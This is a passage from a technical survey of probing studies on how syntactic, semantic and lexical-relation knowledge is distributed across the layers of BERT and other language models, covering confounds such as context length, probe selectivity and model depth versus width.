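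The position weights were much steadier. For tense, the probe relied on the verb or its ending in almost every layer, and for swapped clauses it relied on the conjunction. Only for tree depth did the probe use different words at different layers. Prepositions mattered most at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. A traditional pipeline recognises word classes in a single stage, but here the classes were useful at quite different layers.

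### Context length

Slobodkin and colleagues repeated the original measurements on BERT-base for seven of the tasks, leaving out parts of speech. They reproduced the results but disputed the interpretation, because the tasks differ in how much text their examples involve. They defined context length as the minimum number of tokens (word pieces) a model must process to make the prediction. In practice, they measured it as the distance from the first to the last token that the label concerns. For example, the name "Disney" spans one word, while the link between subject and predicate in "Atmosphere is always fun" spans the whole sentence.

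The expected layer for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations rose as the test data included longer examples. A difference in expected layer between two tasks can therefore reflect the lengths of their examples more than the tasks themselves.

Dependencies and entities show how far this can go. Slobodkin and colleagues sorted the examples into four ranges of context length, and in every range dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But dependencies came out higher when all the dependencies had a context length of nine or more and all the entities had one of three to five. Invented numbers make it easier to see why:

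| | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of short examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 3 | 5 | 90% | 3.2 |
| Dependencies | 2 | 4 | 10% | 3.8 |

Dependencies are one layer lower at each length but 0.6 layers higher overall, because most of them are long. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total.

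The remedy is to give both tasks the same mix of lengths. With $E[\ell \mid c, t]$ for the expected layer of task $t$ at context length $c$, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ for the mix of lengths in task $t_1$, the adjusted difference is

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \big(E[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E[\ell \mid c, t_1]\big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

NDE stands for natural direct effect, a term from causal analysis. In the invented example, the adjustment puts dependencies a full layer below entities. On the real data, two tasks had looked practically level before the adjustment, which increased the difference between them by 1.24 layers, more than fiftyfold. It shrank another difference by 86%, from about 0.85 of a layer to 0.12, and reversed the order of some pairs of tasks.

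Adjusting for example length sometimes supports the pipeline order. In the uncontrolled results for BERT-large, entities came before dependencies. In BERT-base, comparing examples of equal length puts dependencies first, which matches the pipeline order.

Slobodkin and colleagues also counted the possible orders of the seven tasks. Depending on the mix of lengths, a task's expected layer can fall anywhere between its lowest and highest value over the four ranges. If two tasks' ranges of expected layers overlap, either task can come first. Choosing a mix for each task separately gives 196 possible orders, including constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities, coreference, proto-roles.

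The order is looser than the original study suggested, but it isn't arbitrary. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders, and the measurements rule out 96% of them. Semantic roles, for example, stay below coreference whatever the mix of example lengths, though the gap can become negligible. Many of the 196 remaining orders also arise only in extreme datasets, where nearly all the examples of a task have similar lengths.

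### How much comes from the probe

Control tasks, which check a probe against random labels, raise a further doubt about comparing layers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced them and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first context-reading layer, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real part-of-speech labels and 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was only 4.5. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels but 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0.

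Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to recognise the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. If the same is true of BERT, early layers could score well on syntactic tasks without representing syntax any better.

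In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied control tasks to every layer of 25 models, including BERT-base and BERT-large. Their probes identified a word's base form (such as "walk" for "walked") well in early layers and less well in higher ones, but selectivity was near zero throughout. For inflection, such as past tense or plural, selectivity stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 at all depths (the maximum is 1). They caution that base forms are also harder to predict because there are so many. The inflection result shows that a grammatical property, like meaning, can be readable in every layer.

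Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same random label everywhere, so the ideal probe would only memorise labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, even though other experiments in the paper had indicated it was highly selective. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. The representation may well help, since it carries the word's identity.

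*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to tuning the probe for selectivity. It scores a representation by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to learn the probe. If the probe needs many examples before it predicts well, the message gets longer.

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, used this score because a layer with short vectors may get a high mixing weight just to compensate for their length. This problem is serious for XLNet, a related model whose input vectors are far shorter than those of its other layers, but minor for BERT. On five tasks, including coreference and relations, BERT-base's scores rose towards the middle layers and fell towards the top. The same knowledge was in lower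 layers in XLNet and in higher layers in ELECTRA, another relative of BERT that learns to detect replaced words. The location of knowledge therefore depends on how a model was trained as well as on the kind of knowledge.

### Gains from one layer to the next

Even with the same probe and data, the order can depend on whether one looks for the layer with the best score or the layer that adds most. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured what layer $i$ adds to the one just below it:

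$$\mathrm{LCP}_i = \mathrm{Acc}\big([h^{(i)}; h^{(i-1)}]\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(h^{(i-1)}\big)$$

The square brackets mean that the probe receives both layers' vectors, joined end to end. The study covered seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language, and two pairs of syntactic tasks. In each pair, one task should need more processing than the other.

One pair compared words used as their usual part of speech with words used as a less usual one. Accuracy peaked at layer 3.6 on average for the usual cases and 6.1 for the unusual ones, as expected. But the largest gains came in the opposite order, at layer 2.1 for the usual cases and 1.3 for the unusual ones. Unusual uses depend on context, which first becomes available at the first layer.

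The other pair of tasks was finding a word's parent in the parse tree (the word it depends on) and finding that parent's parent. Here the gains did follow the expected order, but only slightly, with the first three layers contributing 67% of the total gain for parents and 61% for grandparents. The patterns also differed between models, and Kunz and Kuhlmann do not consider the results robust.

### The order is weaker, but the spread remains

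The re-analyses support only a loose layer order. Surface features are easiest to read from BERT's lower layers, and in the edge-probing tests parts of speech and constituents tend to improve earlier than coreference. A finer ranking of syntactic and semantic tasks depends on the dataset, the statistic and even the annotation scheme. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) labelled the same sentences with three inventories of semantic roles and found that the choice of inventory affects which layers a probe uses. The original study took its roles from PropBank, the inventory most closely tied to syntax, which may partly explain why they appeared soon after the syntactic tasks.

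These re-analyses do not refute the claim that semantic information is spread across nearly all of BERT's layers. Niu and colleagues rely on that claim when they argue against the expected-layer metric on the grounds that the most semantic tasks cannot be localised. Their "stripes" differ from the original account mainly in dropping the layer order.

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) seem to find the reverse pattern in a much larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. They collected pairs of sentences with the same sequence of word classes but unrelated meanings, as well as pairs of paraphrases. For each layer, they checked whether sentences with similar vectors had partners whose vectors were also similar to each other, on a scale from 0 (unrelated sets) to 1 (perfect agreement). For pairs with the same syntax, the score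 exceeded 0.7 in every layer when they joined the token vectors end to end. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the central ones and clearly lower again only at the last layer. By this measure, meaning is more concentrated than syntax, which is spread widely across the layers.

The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of measurement. The differential scores for BERT show where a probe stops improving. If a syntactic label becomes readable at layer 4 and stays readable to the top, the probe's gains are concentrated around layer 4 even though every later layer also contains the information. The similarity measure also concerns the meaning of a whole sentence, while the relation task concerns how two particular phrases are connected. So the contrast between localised syntax and spread-out semantics describes where labels become easier to extract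 from BERT, and may not hold for other measures or models.

### Could mixed examples produce the spread?

The gradual gains for relations might only reflect examples that become readable at different layers. Several of the re-analyses show this kind of variation.

The clearest case is part-of-speech tagging. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained a separate probe on every layer of a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. For 85% of the test words, all 26 probes were right. Among the remaining 1,720 words, nouns became recognisable in early layers, while accuracy on verbs kept improving for more layers. Adjectives and adverbs got harder to identify towards the top. For some words, the predictions went from right to wrong and back. The Dutch model's probes labelled the adjective "Duitstalig" (German-speaking) correctly at the bottom and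 the top, but as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. If examples settle at different depths in a task this simple, they very probably do so for relations too.

Distance has a similar effect. Jawahar and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell from BERT-base's vector for a masked verb if the verb should be singular or plural. They grouped the sentences by the number of misleading nouns between subject and verb. With no misleading nouns, the probe had made 73% of its total improvement over layer 1 by layer 4. With four, it had made only 35%, and accuracy kept rising until layer 9. The agreement rule is the same in both groups, so the extra layers must be due to the harder sentences.

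Slobodkin and colleagues found that longer examples raise the expected layer for relations, which supports the same conclusion. But the expected layer is an average, so it cannot show whether the gains within one range of lengths are concentrated or spread across layers. Mixed lengths alone also don't explain the spread, because dependencies combine short and long examples too, and their gains remain fairly concentrated.

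The mixing weights give another reason for doubt. If examples differed only in the layer at which they became readable, and the residual connections preserved the information after that, the weights should concentrate in the upper layers while the gains stay gradual. Coreference roughly fits this pattern, but the weights for relations and proto-roles are flat. Either the upper layers lose some of what the lower layers had made readable, or training on the small datasets barely changed the weights.

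Mixed difficulty thus likely explains some of the spread, and perhaps most of it for coreference. Researchers could test how much it explains for relations by grouping examples by context length and the presence of give-away words such as "caused", then measuring the gains within each group. If those gains were concentrated in a few layers, the spread would be largely a property of the dataset. Gradual gains among examples of similar difficulty would be much better evidence that BERT builds up each relation over many layers.

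## BERT-base and BERT-large compared

Google released BERT in two depths, so researchers can check how doubling the number of layers changes which layers matter for a task. Tenney and colleagues ran their eight tasks on the 12-layer BERT-base and the 24-layer BERT-large, and found broadly the same order of tasks in both. The layers that mattered most for a task also had roughly the same relative depth (the layer number divided by the number of layers) in both models, which the paper calls a "stretching effect".

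### A new stage or smaller steps

The extra layers might add a new stage of processing. BERT-large would then do in its first 12 layers roughly what BERT-base does in its whole stack, and use the other 12 for something BERT-base cannot do. In that case, any task that BERT-base already handles should stay at the same absolute layer. Alternatively, the extra layers might divide the same work into smaller steps, so that tasks keep their relative depth and their layer numbers double:

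$$\text{new stage: } \ell_{24} = \ell_{12} \qquad\qquad \text{smaller steps: } \ell_{24} = 2\,\ell_{12}$$

Rogers and colleagues report that, in a separate experiment on syntax, Hewitt and Manning (2019) could best reconstruct the depth of words in a parse tree from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and 14 to 19 of BERT-large. They trained a single linear transformation so that the length of each word's transformed vector matched the word's depth in the tree.

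The best layers in BERT-large are much closer to 11 to 18, the range that would be expected if each layer of BERT-base had become two, than to 6 to 9, the range that would be expected if BERT-large had added a new stage on top. BERT-base's best layers are 6 to 9, and BERT-large's don't overlap with them.

The fit is only approximate, though. BERT-base has 5 layers below its best range, 4 in it and 3 above it, while BERT-large has 13, 6 and 5. Stretching the model evenly would have doubled each number, to 10, 8 and 6, but eight of the twelve extra layers are below the range. I would not rely much on these counts, because the ends of a "best range" depend on how far below the peak a layer can score and still be included.

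 They do suggest that the stretching is uneven.

### What the larger model gains

The edge-probing study by Tenney and colleagues tested both models with the same style of probe. The table gives F1 scores for probes that mix all the layers, and their gain over probes that receive only the input vectors.

| Task | F1, BERT-base | F1, BERT-large | Gain from context, base | Gain from context, large |
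|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 96.2 | 96.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | 91.3 | 92.3 | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| Coreference | 90.2 | 91.4 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles | 86.1 | 85.8 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Relations | 82.0 | 82.4 | 24.6 | 26.2 |
| Winograd coreference | 54.9 | 61.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |

The last row reports an extra test of coreference that grammar alone cannot settle. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", the probe has to predict whether "they" refers to the characters or the audiences. BERT-base does little better than guessing.

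BERT-large leads BERT-base by about one point on average across the study's ten datasets, but by only 0.4 points without the Winograd test. Tenney and colleagues took the Winograd result as a sign that deeper models may do better on difficult semantic tasks. However, it is the least certain result in the table, because the dataset is small and the 95% confidence interval for BERT-large is about six points either way.

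On the other semantic tasks, doubling the number of layers makes little difference to what a probe can extract. This helps to interpret the gradual gains for relations, which in BERT-large continue across nearly all 24 layers but total only 1.6 points more than BERT-base's gains over 12. The average gain per layer falls from 2.05 points to 1.09. This pattern would result if BERT-large made similar progress in smaller steps. If the extra layers added a new stage of processing, BERT-large should have made most of BERT-base's gain by layer 12 and then either levelled off or gone well beyond it.

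When the probe receives only the top layer and the input vectors, BERT-large averages 84.2 over the ten datasets, slightly below BERT-base at 84.8. Mixing all the layers raises BERT-base by 1.5 points and BERT-large by 3.1. So the larger model has more of this information in usable form, but less of it at the top. This fits the conjecture by Rogers and colleagues that a deeper model has more room below its specialised top layers.

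### Why spread-out tasks are a poor test of stretching

The next table halves BERT-large's summary statistics to put them on a 12-layer scale. The halved numbers are predictions rather than measurements. They are the values BERT-base would have if BERT-large stretched the same pattern evenly over twice as many layers.

| Task | Centre of gravity, BERT-large | Halved | Expected layer, BERT-large | Halved |
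|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 13.16 | 6.6 | 4.64 | 2.3 |
| Semantic roles | 13.63 | 6.8 | 6.54 | 3.3 |
| Coreference | 15.80 | 7.9 | 9.47 | 4.7 |
| Proto-roles | 12.72 | 6.4 | 9.93 | 5.0 |
| Relations | 12.83 | 6.4 | 9.40 | 4.7 |

If a task's mixing weights are equal across layers, its centre of gravity is layer 12 in BERT-large and layer 6 in BERT-base, which is the same relative depth. The weights for proto-roles and relations are nearly equal, so their centres of gravity would roughly double from BERT-base to BERT-large almost regardless of what the extra layers do.

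Coreference is a better test of stretching. Its centre of gravity in BERT-large is 15.80, but BERT-base has only 12 layers and still scores within 1.2 points of BERT-large. The layers most useful for coreference must therefore be lower in BERT-base, as stretching predicts. However, the expected layer for coreference in BERT-large is 9.47, which would fit inside a 12-layer model without stretching, so BERT-large's values alone don't establish stretching. The evidence for it comes from Tenney and colleagues, who plotted the two models side by side and observed that the most important layers keep their relative position.

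Their appendix also includes ELMo, which has only two contextual layers above its word vectors. The mixing weights for relations and proto-roles are only weakly concentrated in ELMo too, so flat weights for these tasks are not limited to deep transformers. Weak concentration is not very surprising, though, with only three levels to weight.

For coreference, by contrast, the weights are only weakly concentrated in ELMo but favour the upper layers in BERT, and BERT-large's F1 is 7.4 points higher than ELMo's. This gives some support to the idea that a semantic property looks more localised when a model represents it better. But ELMo and BERT also differ in architecture and training, so depth may not be the reason.

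### Width and size changed too

BERT-large is wider than BERT-base as well as deeper. Its vectors have 1,024 numbers instead of 768, each layer has 16 attention heads instead of 12, and the model has about three times as many parameters.

A rough count shows how much of the growth comes from depth. With vectors of width $d$, a layer's attention step has four weight matrices of size $d \times d$, and its feed-forward network has two of size $d \times 4d$. That makes about $12d^2$ parameters per layer:

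$$12 \cdot 768^2 \approx 7.1 \text{ million}, \qquad 12 \cdot 1024^2 \approx 12.6 \text{ million}$$

Adding 12 more layers of the same width to BERT-base would increase it from 110 million parameters to about 195 million. BERT-large has 340 million, so well over half of the added parameters come from its greater width.

Any difference in scores could therefore come from width or total size rather than depth. A wider vector also gives the probe more dimensions to use. The Winograd gain, if it is real, might also have appeared in a wide 12-layer model. Separating these explanations requires training models at different depths while controlling for width and total size.

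Width is a less serious confound for where tasks are located, since there is no obvious reason why wider vectors alone would move the best layers for syntax from 6–9 to 14–19. But width could affect how evenly the tasks spread across the extra layers. If a wider layer can do more in one step, some tasks may need fewer of the extra layers than others.

### Smaller steps can be wasteful or useful

Even if BERT-large only does the same work as BERT-base in smaller steps, its extra layers could still make the result more accurate, as a small calculation illustrates. Multiplying 1 by $1 + 1/12$ twelve times gives 2.613, an approximation of the constant $e$, which is about 2.718. Multiplying 1 by $1 + 1/24$ twenty-four times gives 2.664. The second calculation looks like a stretched version of the first, since the two are almost level halfway through, at 1.617 and 1.632, but its final error is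 about half as large.

A transformer layer likewise adds a correction to its input vector, and a larger number of smaller corrections might produce a better final vector. They might also bring no improvement if 12 layers were already enough for the task. A plot of relative depth would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring what the model can do.

Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of attention fit the idea that each layer of BERT-large makes a smaller change, but only loosely. The share that other words supply at each layer's attention step is about a fifth lower in BERT-large than in BERT-base, but BERT-large has twice as many layers. It therefore seems to mix information between words somewhat less per layer but more in total.

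### Mapping a 28-layer model onto a 48-layer one

Probes can compare models only on properties that someone has labelled. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared whole vectors instead. They used two Qwen 2.5 models, which predict the next word piece from the preceding text. The smaller has 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, and the larger has 14 billion and 48 layers.

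The method needs two models that split text into the same word pieces, so that each vector in one has a counterpart in the other. Ideally, the models should also be trained independently, because a small model trained to imitate the large one would be expected to have similar layers.

For every pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map that takes the small model's vector at layer $m$ and predicts the large model's vector at layer $l$. With $f_{lm}$ for the map, the relative error is

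$$\frac{\big\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} - f_{lm}\big(h_m^{\text{1.5B}}\big) \big\rVert}{\big\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} \big\rVert}$$

An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and always predicting a vector of zeros gives an error of 1. With 28 layers in one model and 48 in the other, there are 1,344 maps.

If the large model used its extra layers for new computation, many of its 48 layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the small model, and only about 28 should be predictable. If it spread the same computation over more layers, each of its layers should match well with the small model's layer at the same relative depth. For example, layer 24 of the large model should match layer 14 of the small one.

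Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the errors formed a clear diagonal, although some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the small one than a model that does entirely new computations.

This extends the stretching effect from eight labelled tasks to the vectors as a whole, and from BERT to a newer kind of model. But a diagonal is not strong evidence against new computation. Both models start from the same word pieces and learn to predict the next one, and the residual connections make neighbouring layers similar. Two networks that gradually transform the same input towards the same target will tend to match best at equal relative depth, even if one also does extra computation along the way.

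The error measure could easily miss what the large model adds. If a map predicts everything in the large model's vector except one new component, at right angles to the rest and a tenth as long as the whole vector, the relative error is only 0.1. But that component could hold the answer to a question the small model cannot answer.

Mapping between two independently trained 48-layer models would give a useful baseline, since even these would not predict each other perfectly. If the 28-layer model predicted the large model's vectors as well as the other 48-layer model did, there would be little sign of new computation. A clear gap would show that the large model contains something the small one lacks, though its greater width could be the cause. The two Qwen models differ about ninefold in parameters, so this comparison has the same confound as BERT-base and BERT-large, but to a greater degree.

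The stretching result also has to be reconciled with the tendency of deeper models to perform better. Across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance even after controlling for other factors related to scale. Developers who build deeper models may also use better data and training methods, so this analysis can't establish that depth itself caused the improvement. Csordás and colleagues base their claim that much of the depth is wasted mainly on separate experiments in which they skipped layers.

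### Do modern models keep BERT's order?

Versions of Li and Subramani's study of 25 models differ on whether BERT's layer order holds in newer models. An October 2025 version, under a different title, covered eight linguistic tasks in English on models from BERT to Llama 3.1. It placed syntax in the early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations in the later layers, and concluded that modern models learn the same pipeline as BERT.

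The latest version, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026 as *Model Internal Sleuthing*, still covers 25 models but concentrates on two properties of single words, their base form and their inflection, in six languages. It no longer lists the broader claim about syntax, semantics and discourse among its main findings. This doesn't refute the earlier result, but citing the 2026 paper in support of it would be wrong.

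The finding that inflection is readable at every depth appears in both versions. It holds from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B, so a grammatical property can stay readable in every layer of models with very different depths. Such a property isn't confined to a narrow range of layers that could widen in a deeper model.

Li and Subramani also tried to change a word's inflection by adding a vector to the model's internal vectors, a method called steering. Steering was less effective in the middle layers that some models compress into a few dominant directions, even though probes still read the inflection accurately there. They measured success by whether a probe's prediction changed, not by what the model wrote. Even by this measure, layers where a property is equally readable can differ in how easily an experimenter can alter it.

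Neither of the two properties is a sentence-level semantic relation, so the 2026 results don't show whether newer models spread coreference or cause and effect across their layers as BERT does.

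## Relations between words and concepts

Tenney and colleagues measured how knowledge of relations within a sentence is spread across BERT's layers. Lexical relations, such as a beagle being a dog, don't depend on any one sentence. In this example, "dog" is the hypernym, the more general word, and "beagle" is the hyponym, the more specific one. Synonyms share a meaning, antonyms have opposite meanings, and a meronym names a part of something ("wheel" for "car").

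Lexical relations might be found near the bottom of the stack, since the fixed word vectors of older methods such as Word2Vec and fastText already carry a lot of information about which words are related. BERT's input vectors are also fixed, so "beagle" and "dog" might be recognisable as related before layer 1, and mixing in context might only blur the relation. But many words have several senses. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so its vector can't indicate the right hypernym until attention has brought in other words.

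### Similar words drift apart, but probes still relate them

*Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) looked for word meanings at each layer of 12-layer BERT models in six languages. For each word, they ran up to 100 sentences containing it through the model and averaged the word's vectors at each layer, which removes much of the effect of context. For English, they checked whether word pairs that people rate as similar also had similar vectors.

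The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.50 for the input vectors and stayed near 0.51 through layer 4. It fell to 0.36 at layer 9 and recovered slightly to 0.39 at layer 12. Results on word analogies were also best at layers 2 and 4 and worst at layer 9. Averaging several lower layers worked better than any single layer, so Vulić and colleagues concluded that lexical knowledge is mainly in the lower layers but spread over several of them.

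The dip and partial recovery also appear in newer models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes recover the input word from its vector best in the earliest layers, less well in the middle, somewhat better after that and worse again near the top. The paper cautions against assuming that representations shift smoothly from words to meanings with depth.

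Besides measuring similarity between vectors, Vulić and colleagues trained a classifier to label word pairs as synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms, meronyms or unrelated. When each word was encoded on its own, the classifier reached an F1 of 68.8 using the average of the input vectors and the first two layers, and 68.3 using the top layer alone. The relation is therefore about as easy to extract from the top layer as from the bottom ones, even though similarity between top-layer vectors is a much poorer guide to meaning.

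These figures look less impressive beside a control in which the same classifier scored 47.3 with random vectors, which contain no information about meaning. Guessing among five equally common labels would give about 20. The classifier had presumably learned which words tend to occur with which label. "Animal", for example, is the more general word in most pairs that contain it. A test of lexical relations has to prevent this kind of memorisation or measure how much it contributes to the score.

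### Commonsense questions at each layer of BERT

Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, used a question-answering task to test relations between concepts. Their main dataset, CommonsenseQA, is built from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday knowledge in which labelled links join pairs of concepts. For example, one type of link connects "bird" to places where birds are found, such as "cage", "windowsill" and "countryside". Crowd workers wrote questions that mention the first concept and have exactly one of the three linked concepts as the right answer. Each question also has two more wrong answers that are not linked to the first concept in ConceptNet, so guessing among the five options gives 20% accuracy.

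BERT-base reads the question together with one candidate answer at a time. A linear classifier scores each candidate from the vector for the special symbol at the start of the text, and the highest-scoring candidate is the model's answer. Cui and colleagues attached this classifier to each of the 12 layers in turn. They tested both a frozen BERT and one fine-tuned for the task.

| Layer the classifier reads | Accuracy, frozen BERT (%) | Accuracy, fine-tuned BERT (%) |
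|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 21.9 | 37.6 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 40.3 |
| 5 | 32.4 | 45.0 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 46.0 |
| 7 | 33.0 | 48.7 |
| 8 | 33.6 | 49.4 |
| 9 | 32.5 | 51.5 |
| 10 | 33.7 | 53.4 |
| 11 | 35.5 | 56.5 |
| 12 | 39.2 | 58.6 |

Cui and colleagues concluded from the frozen results that commonsense knowledge is held more in the higher layers. The top layer scores best, but accuracy doesn't rise steadily with depth. The first three layers score at chance, layer 4 adds 12 points, the next six layers add nothing, and the last two add 5.5 points between them. With 1,147 questions, a score near 33% has a margin of error of almost three points either way, so the small differences between layers 4 and 10 mean little.

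Accuracy stays almost exactly at 33.3% from layer 4 to layer 10. The classifier would get this score if it could tell which three candidates ConceptNet links to the question's concept, then chose among them at random, so those links may be all it has picked up by then. Choosing between a cage, a windowsill and the countryside depends on the rest of the question, and only the last two layers seem to help with that. This is speculation, since a different mix of right and wrong choices could give the same accuracy. Counting how often the classifier picks an unlinked candidate would be an easy way to check.

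Layers 1 to 3 may also hold lexical knowledge even though accuracy there is at chance. The classifier receives only the vector for the start symbol, so it can't detect a relation in the vectors for "bird" and "cage" until attention has carried it into that vector. Accuracy might rise at layer 4 because this information arrives there. Vulić and colleagues left the start symbol out of their word vectors because including it made the results worse, and they found the most lexical information in these early layers.

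The fine-tuned column rises at every layer, from 23% to 59%, but each row is a separate model, and the one with its classifier on layer 3 has only three layers to learn the task with. The rise therefore shows that BERT can learn to answer more questions when more of its layers are kept. This is evidence of how much computation the task needs, but little evidence of where BERT held the knowledge before fine-tuning.

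### Does BERT use the links?

Cui and colleagues also examined attention from the answer's words to the question's words. Without fine-tuning, the most accurate of BERT's 144 attention heads (parallel attention calculations, twelve per layer) gave its highest weight to the question's concept in 46.8% of cases. The average over all heads was 12.4%, barely above the 10.5% expected by chance, so the links appear in relatively few heads. After fine-tuning, the best head for eleven of thirteen relation types was in layer 8 or 9. For antonyms it was in layer 4.

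This test's chance baseline is easy to beat because it treats every word in the question alike, including "the" and "of". A head that favours nouns would beat it without any knowledge of birds and cages. A second test avoids this problem by comparing the five candidate answers to the same question. In the top layer of the fine-tuned model, the candidate with the strongest attention to the question's concept was also the model's choice 45.9% of the time, averaged over the heads. The figure was 28.4% in frozen BERT, against 20% by chance.

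That is still only a correlation, but disabling heads gives more direct evidence. Accuracy fell much faster when Cui and colleagues first disabled the heads whose attention best picked out the right answer than when they started with the heads that did this worst. The fine-tuned model thus seems to rely on these links, though it may have learned to do so during fine-tuning. The right answer was the candidate that appeared most often with the question's concept in Wikipedia documents for only 18.2% of questions, so simple co-occurrence is an unlikely explanation.

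### WordNet in BERT and its relatives

Questions about birds and cages test both lexical knowledge and the ability to read a sentence. In *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) isolated one relation, hypernymy, and compared nine kinds of model. They took the hypernym relations from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that arranges word senses in a hierarchy from general to specific.

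For each concept, they ran a sentence using the word in the right sense through the model and kept the vector for that word. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer to take two such vectors, from different sentences, and predict whether the first concept lies above the second in the hierarchy, as "dog" lies above "poodle". No concept in the test data appeared in training, and most concepts appeared about equally often as the general and the specific member of a pair. With random vectors, the probe did no better than chance, so memorisation is much less of a concern here.

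| Model | Layers | Best single layer | F1 at that layer | F1 with all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 10 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 14 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 5 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 13 | 83.1 | 82.2 |
| XLNet-base | 12 | 4 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| XLNet-large | 24 | 6 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 | 12 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 12 | 4 | 81.9 | 82.3 |
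| GPT-2 | 12 | 6 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 13 | 80.3 | 79.5 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT are variants of BERT, and GPT-2 is an older model that predicts the next word. Aspillaga and colleagues plotted each layer's scores and interpreted the curves as showing that BERT and RoBERTa encode the hierarchy in their top layers, XLNet and ALBERT in their first layers, and GPT-2 throughout. They add that the pattern depends on the kind of model, not its size.

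The best layers in the table only partly fit this. RoBERTa-base peaks at layer 5 of 12, and ALBERT-base peaks at its top layer while the larger ALBERT peaks at layer 4. The two BERTs don't match the stretching effect either. It would put BERT-large's peak at layer 20, but the peak is at layer 14. When neighbouring layers score within a point of each other, though, the best one is partly a matter of luck, so neither the agreements nor the exceptions are strong evidence.

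Most of what a probe can learn about hypernymy is available from the word alone, without context. Word2Vec reaches 76.8 on the same test, and GloVe, another method with fixed vectors, reaches 78.8. Using all of BERT-large's layers together raises the score by only three to five points. In the relation task of Tenney and colleagues, by contrast, context added 26 points.

Context sometimes even hurts performance. For names of taxonomic groups, such as families and genera of plants and animals, BERT scored 48 and GPT-2 only 30, while Word2Vec scored 69. Aspillaga and colleagues suspect that the sentences mislead the models because another name would often have fitted the same sentence just as well.

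They also conclude that larger models hold better semantic knowledge. On the best single layer, the larger version scores 4.5 points higher for ELMo, but only 0.5 to 1.3 points higher for RoBERTa, GPT-2, ALBERT and the encoder-decoder model T5. XLNet loses half a point, and BERT's score doesn't change. Each score has a reported margin of error of about one point, so the effect is clear only for ELMo, which is not a transformer. Vulić and colleagues likewise found only a slight gain from BERT-large, whose best correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.531, against 0.518 for BERT-base.

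Direct questions to the two models give the same impression. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which both BERTs completed sentences such as "a robin is a ...". Each model got about 40% of the sentences right on its first guess and all of them within five guesses. The experiment used only 18 words, so it could have missed a moderate difference between them.

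A probe that classifies one pair at a time may also overstate what a model knows. Aspillaga and colleagues used such a probe's predictions to rebuild a small part of WordNet with 46 concepts, then counted the edits needed to turn the result into the correct tree. BERT-large came closest, needing about 49 edits, compared with 59 for Word2Vec. Its tree had the correct main categories but made mistakes in the finer distinctions.

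### Structure before and after fine-tuning

A classifier can read a relation from BERT's vectors even if BERT does not arrange them by relation. Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, tested the two separately. Gawin used 3,600 pairs of concepts from ConceptNet, divided equally among category relations ("dog" and "animal"), part–whole relations ("wheel" and "car") and functional relations ("stove" and "cooking"). BERT-base received each pair without a surrounding sentence, and Gawin used the vector for the start symbol.

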